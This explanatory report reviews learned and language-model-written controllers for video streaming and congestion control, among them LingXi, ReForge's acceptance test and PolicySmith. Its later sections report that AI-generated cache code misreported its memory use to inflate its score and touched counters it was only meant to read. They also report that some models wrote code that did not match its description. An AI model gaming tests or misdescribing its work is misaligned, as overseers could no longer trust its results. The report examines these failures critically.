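An average score can rise even when some calls get much worse. If one call in 1,000 fell from a video score of 4.17 to 1 and every other call gained 0.0052, the mean would still rise by 0.002, as it did in the test, but 25,000 of 25 million calls would have the lower score of 1. The share of calls rated poor is a better measure of such failures because it counts bad calls directly, though people whose call breaks down completely may be less likely to leave a rating.

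The evidence on severe failures comes from the laboratory. Khairy and colleagues replayed 30 network profiles and made 15 calls on each. The profiles covered random loss, bursts of loss, fixed bandwidth, fluctuating bandwidth and 4G conditions. The neural network's average reward was 0.085 higher than the old estimator's, and more than 40% of the total gain came from three profiles with heavy loss. The largest decrease on any profile was 0.008, so they conclude that the gains "do not come at the cost of occasional severe regressions".

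That conclusion is too strong. Each of the 30 figures is itself an average, so 14 good calls could mask one terrible one. The test was also too small to find rare failures reliably. If a fault affected one call in 1,000, a test of 450 calls would have a 64% chance of missing it. The laboratory results are good evidence that the new estimator doesn't do badly on average on any of these 30 kinds of connection, but they don't establish that its worst calls are no worse than before.

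Researchers also disagree about whether this task needs reinforcement learning. Song and Meo argue in *Debunking Reinforcement Learning for Bandwidth Estimation in Real-Time Communications* that a simple regressor, a model trained to predict one number from others, is enough.

### Learning one parameter at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, which has about 400 million daily users, kept its hand-written bitrate algorithm and let a learned system adjust one number in it. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level QoE*, describe the system, LingXi. The algorithm, HYB, picks the highest bitrate that satisfies

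chunk size / predicted speed < β × seconds of video in the buffer

A lower β makes the player more cautious. With six seconds of video in the buffer and a predicted speed of 2 Mbps, a β of 0.9 allows chunks of up to 10.8 megabits, and a β of 0.4 allows up to 4.8 megabits. If the actual speed is only 1 Mbps, a 10.8-megabit chunk stalls the video for 4.8 seconds, while a 4.8-megabit chunk arrives before the buffer runs out.

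LingXi sets β separately for each viewer. Its neural network estimates how likely a viewer is to leave after a stall, based on recent speeds, bitrates and stalls, and on how that viewer responded to earlier stalls. Once a viewer has had two stalls, LingXi simulates further viewing with several values of β and adopts the one with the lowest predicted rate of leaving. This runs in a background process, at most once or twice a day for a typical active user.

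Jia and colleagues did not let the neural network choose bitrates itself because running it takes hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary bitrate decision, and because the randomness of human behaviour can make its predictions wrong. HYB chooses them instead, so its safeguards remain. As long as β is below 1 and the predicted speed is correct, the next chunk arrives before the buffer empties, however badly the network misjudges the viewer.

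Jia and colleagues tested LingXi for ten days on 8% of Kuaishou's traffic. For the first five days, both groups used the old settings, which showed how much the groups already differed. The researchers then switched LingXi on for one group and subtracted the earlier difference from the later one. Stall time fell by 1.29%, bitrate rose by 0.10% and total viewing time rose by 0.15%.

These effects are small partly because more than 90% of Kuaishou's users have no stalls on a given day. In detailed logs from one user in 1,000, stall time fell by up to 15% among users with connections slower than 2 Mbps. An operator can learn more about poorly served users from this breakdown than from the Teams results, although it still averages over everyone in each speed range.

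LingXi's objective is to keep viewers from leaving, so it takes more risks with those who stay through stalls. It raised β to 0.9 for one patient viewer and lowered it to 0.7 only after that viewer had left during several short stalls. Someone who puts up with stalls because no better connection is available could therefore get more of them.

### How common this pattern is

Meta (2024) reports that it also adopted machine learning for bandwidth estimation in calls, after years of hand-tuning parameters had made its existing system more complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems in its field generally confine learning to a narrow component, as Kuaishou did. In Meta's bidding system, for example, the learner tunes the parameters of an existing controller.

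The survey also notes that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations. It calls for evidence of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its developers measured the effects. The Teams paper provides most of this evidence but describes no fallback. Companies have little reason to publish accounts of controllers they withdrew, so published cases probably make such releases look more successful than they are.

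### Different winners on different networks

A controller that passes its release test may later run on networks the test didn't include. He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, simulated this with nine collections of traces. They started with five collections they label 3G, although these include American broadband measurements and traces from Puffer, the live-television site. They then introduced the other four one at a time: 4G, 5G, Wi-Fi and Norwegian 3G.

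The study used five existing controllers. Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE are neural networks trained on the first five collections. RobustMPC and FDASH are hand-written. FDASH uses fuzzy logic, in which a buffer can be partly "short" and partly "long". The table gives the average linear QoE per chunk for some of these controllers and for BBA. In the table, "ReForge" means a set of rules that decides which of the five controllers chooses each bitrate.

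| Controller | First five collections | 4G | 5G | Wi-Fi | Norwegian 3G | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 | 1.41 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 | 1.66 |
| FDASH | 1.34 | −3.82 | 4.03 | −13.48 | −4.98 | −1.28 |
| BBA | 1.12 | 2.26 | 3.67 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 1.38 |
| ReForge, first rules | 1.58 | 2.34 | 1.43 | 1.63 | −0.47 | 1.43 |
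| ReForge, revised rules | 1.58 | 2.70 | 3.83 | 2.12 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Best of the five for each collection | 1.59 | 2.77 | 4.03 | 2.16 | −0.13 | 1.86 |

Pensieve has the highest average score of the five controllers on the networks it was trained for, but on 5G it scores less than a third as much as BBA, which uses only the buffer level. The other two neural controllers do about as badly on 5G. Tests on familiar networks did not reveal this weakness, since all three neural controllers had beaten RobustMPC by almost the same margin.

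FDASH shows that a controller isn't necessarily reliable just because a person wrote it. It has the best score on 5G but a disastrous −13.48 on Wi-Fi, which means roughly three seconds of stalling for every four-second chunk. An operator who had tested only on 5G would have chosen FDASH, and one who had tested only on the first five collections would have chosen Pensieve. RobustMPC, the best single controller overall, comes first on two of the four later collections and never has a disastrous score.

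### Why retraining changes old behaviour

Training a controller further on a new kind of network can worsen its decisions on the old ones, as it did for Sage.

Suppose a simple controller sets its target bitrate by multiplying the measured speed by a single weight, 0.7. Retraining it on data from a new, steady network, where a higher target is safe, raises the weight to 0.9. On an old, unsteady 1 Mbps connection, the target then rises from 0.7 to 0.9 Mbps, although the connection has not changed, and the video may start to stall. A neural network with thousands of weights can treat the two cases differently, but if the new data contain no unsteady connections, nothing in training discourages the harmful change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new data reduces it but does not guarantee that every old decision is preserved.

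One alternative is to keep the controllers unchanged and learn only which one to use. For video calls, Gottipati, Khairy and colleagues (2024) did this with Ivy, a small neural network that picks one of several existing bandwidth estimators. In their tests, Ivy improved QoE by 5.9% to 11.2% over the individual estimators. On their project page, *Offline Meta-learning for Real-time Bandwidth Estimation*, they criticize periodic retraining of a single model because it often causes catastrophic forgetting.

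But a neural selector can also forget. He and Liu trained one to choose among their five controllers and retrained it as new networks arrived. Over three repetitions, all 24 retrained versions scored higher on the newest network but noticeably lower on at least one of the first five collections. When they deployed the retrained selectors anyway, the average on those five collections fell from 1.55 to 1.44. The overall average ended at 1.52, below what RobustMPC achieves alone.

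### Revising rules instead of weights

ReForge keeps the five controllers fixed and has a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write and revise the selection rules. A rule might be "if throughput is high and the buffer is full, use RobustMPC". Each condition holds to some degree between 0 and 1, and a rule's strength is the product of these degrees.

One rule selects RobustMPC when throughput is high and the buffer is full. If a speed of 5 Mbps counts as "high" to degree 0.7 and the buffer is "full" to degree 0.9, the rule has a strength of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A second rule, "if throughput is medium, use Pensieve", might have a strength of 0.3. RobustMPC then chooses the next bitrate because its rule is stronger. To prevent rapid switching, a new controller takes over only if its rule is stronger by a set margin and the current controller has run for a minimum number of chunks.

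When a new network arrives, ReForge updates the rules in four steps:

1. It records 16 sessions on the new network.
2. It replays each session 512 times with different random delays, and measures the current rules and each of the five controllers.
3. The language model reads the results for every network so far and writes a new set of rules. It sees the later networks only under labels such as "Network-1", so it can't rely on what it may know about a collection.
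4. A simulator compares the new rules with the current ones on every network so far. ReForge deploys the new rules only if they pass an acceptance test.

The test has two conditions. If Q(new, u) is the new rules' average QoE on network collection u, and Q(current, u) is that of the current rules, then

average of Q(new, u) over all u ≥ average of Q(current, u) over all u + 0.01

Q(new, u) ≥ best Q so far on u − 0.01, for every u

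The first condition requires a real improvement overall, and the second forbids achieving it by doing worse on an earlier network. For example, with eight collections, a revision that raises the Wi-Fi score by 0.40 and lowers the score on one old collection by 0.03 improves the average by 0.046 but fails the second condition. The second condition uses the best score so far rather than the latest one, because otherwise ten revisions could each lower the score on the same network by 0.01, for a total loss of 0.10.

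Even the average score over 8,192 simulated sessions varies by 0.026 from one random set of sessions to another, which is more than the threshold of 0.01. ReForge can still detect a difference of 0.01 because it replays the same sessions, with the same delays, under both sets of rules. Its simulator runs 8,192 sessions in about half a second on a graphics processor, compared with 220 seconds for an ordinary version.

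### What the acceptance test achieved and what it allows

After all four networks had arrived, the revised rules averaged 1.79 over the nine collections, compared with 1.43 for the first rules and 1.66 for RobustMPC. The score on the first five collections changed by no more than 0.003 at any stage. He and Liu also ran the rules in a real video player, with connections slowed to match 27 of the traces. The revised rules scored 2.52 and RobustMPC 2.31, and stalls fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds per session. They haven't yet tested the rules on live viewers.

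Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the language model. A program that made random changes to the rules, subject to the same test, reached 1.77. But it took 83 minutes per round, compared with 2.6 minutes for the language model, and none of its changes passed the test for the last two networks. Only 12 of the language model's 40 proposals passed the test.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the number of networks grows. With nine collections, a revision that helps only one has to raise that collection's score by at least 0.09, whereas with 100 it would have to raise the score by a full point. In one run that He and Liu describe, this delayed a useful change. Four proposals in a row improved only 5G, and the test rejected them all because the average rose too little. The change passed later, when the language model combined it with improvements for two other networks.

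The second condition applies to the average on each network, so a few sessions can get much worse without violating it. Suppose a revision made one session in 100 worse by one point per chunk and left the rest unchanged. The average would fall by 0.01, which the condition permits. In each affected session, the loss over a whole video would equal about 11 seconds of extra stalling. The simulator already replays every session, so an operator could add a third condition on the worst 1% of sessions with little extra work.

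The simulator also needs the link's true speed at each moment, but a real player's requests bias its measurements of that speed. He and Liu suggest estimating the speed with the method of Alomar and colleagues, which would make the replays approximate. The simulator's error might then exceed an acceptance threshold as small as 0.01.

### Control code written by language models

Language models can also write the controller itself, and the kind of controller they produce depends on what engineers ask for. In NADA, described in *Designing Network Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2024), a language model proposes new inputs and neural network designs for a bitrate controller, which is then trained by reinforcement learning. The finished controller is still a neural network and is no easier to read than Pensieve.

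PolicySmith, described in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), searches for rules suited to one particular setting and produces them as ordinary code. A language model writes a batch of candidates, a test program scores them, and the model receives the best ones as examples for the next batch.

For congestion control, a language model wrote 100 candidate programs to run inside the Linux kernel, where a faulty program can crash the whole computer. Linux therefore checks such programs with a built-in verifier before they run. On the first attempt, 63% of the candidates passed, and another 19% passed after the model revised them using the error messages. Many failures came from arithmetic that the kernel doesn't allow or from a missing check for division by zero. More recent language models may well make fewer such mistakes.

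This verifier checks that a controller won't crash the computer, not how well it works. On an emulated 12 Mbps link, the candidates that passed used between 23% and 98% of the capacity, with average queuing delays from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

Other projects start from a heuristic that already works. *Crucible* (2025) gives a language model a controller's code and logs, picks out cases where the controller does much worse than a reference controller, and has the model rewrite the code. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (He, Gottipati and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to modify a production version of BBR with 31 functions and more than 1,000 lines. The best modified version raised throughput by 27%, with a negligible effect on delay.

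Each candidate's score was its relative gain in throughput minus ten times its relative increase in delay, averaged over 408 emulated conditions. This average can hide failures, as the Teams results can. The score also doesn't measure the effect on other people's traffic, so crowding out Cubic to gain throughput would raise a version's score. Someone still has to check the code for such behaviour, which is possible because the code is readable.

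In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a language model makes the congestion control decisions. A second model, GPT-5, reads logs of those decisions and writes rules that describe them. According to these rules, the controller enlarges its window only when no packets have needed resending, delay is stable and throughput isn't falling. The rules are a surrogate model of the controller, so it may depart from them in situations the logs don't cover.

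### Errors that readable code can contain

The clearest evidence about errors comes from another area of computing. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rules for what a cache, which stores recently used data, should discard when it is full. Both methods it tested produced faulty code.

In the first method, a language model improved its rules over 50 rounds of testing. Several of the resulting programs, including the highest-scoring one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored item but used up to 40. The cache therefore held more items than its limit allowed, which inflated the score. In the second method, a coding agent edited the software directly in ten separate attempts. Four of the ten programs altered internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another released the same memory twice, an error that can crash a program but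 that the tests did not trigger.

All of this code was readable, but the tests didn't catch these faults, and the search even favoured one because it raised the score. A congestion controller could similarly raise its score by misreporting its own losses, if the scoring program relied on the controller's figures.

Vulcan's remedy is to let the language model write only the decision formula, in a restricted language without memory allocation, pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid program in this language therefore finishes and can't corrupt memory. Developers write the surrounding code, including the code that measures the results. These restrictions make readable code safer in these respects, but they don't limit how bad the formula's decisions can be. An engineer would still need to test or verify those decisions, as with a neural network.

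### Whether anyone understands the code

According to He and Liu, a person can read what each of ReForge's revisions changed because the set of rules is so small. In the run they describe in detail, the set grew from three rules to seven. But when they compared three language models, two wrote rules that the measurements didn't support, or code that didn't match its description. An engineer who read only the description would have misunderstood those programs.

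The ComTree study by Jia and colleagues uses language models to choose the most understandable of many decision trees. It also tests understandability indirectly, since a tree that is easy to understand should also be easy to improve. A language model adapted three trees to one trace from a 5G network. After the changes, the tree rated most understandable, which uses only three measurements, did best, scoring 4.16 compared with RobustMPC's 4.12. A larger ComTree tree came second, and PiTree's tree, which uses 14 measurements, came last.

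With only three trees, this order had a one-in-six chance of matching the ratings by luck. Language models did both the rating and the editing, so the experiment measures what is easy for language models to work with. Their reasons always included tree depth and the consistent use of measurements, but mentioned whether the thresholds were sensible only 20% of the time. The thresholds matter most to an engineer who has to predict when a player will change bitrate.

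Researchers could test human understanding directly by showing engineers an old and a new set of rules, asking which networks the change would affect and in which direction, and comparing their answers with a replay.

An engineer who understood ReForge's rules perfectly would know only which controller takes charge, and three of the five controllers are neural networks. But with a handful of rules and a few measurements, the engineer could easily confirm some useful limits on paper, such as that FDASH never takes over below a chosen speed, and could repeat the check after every revision.
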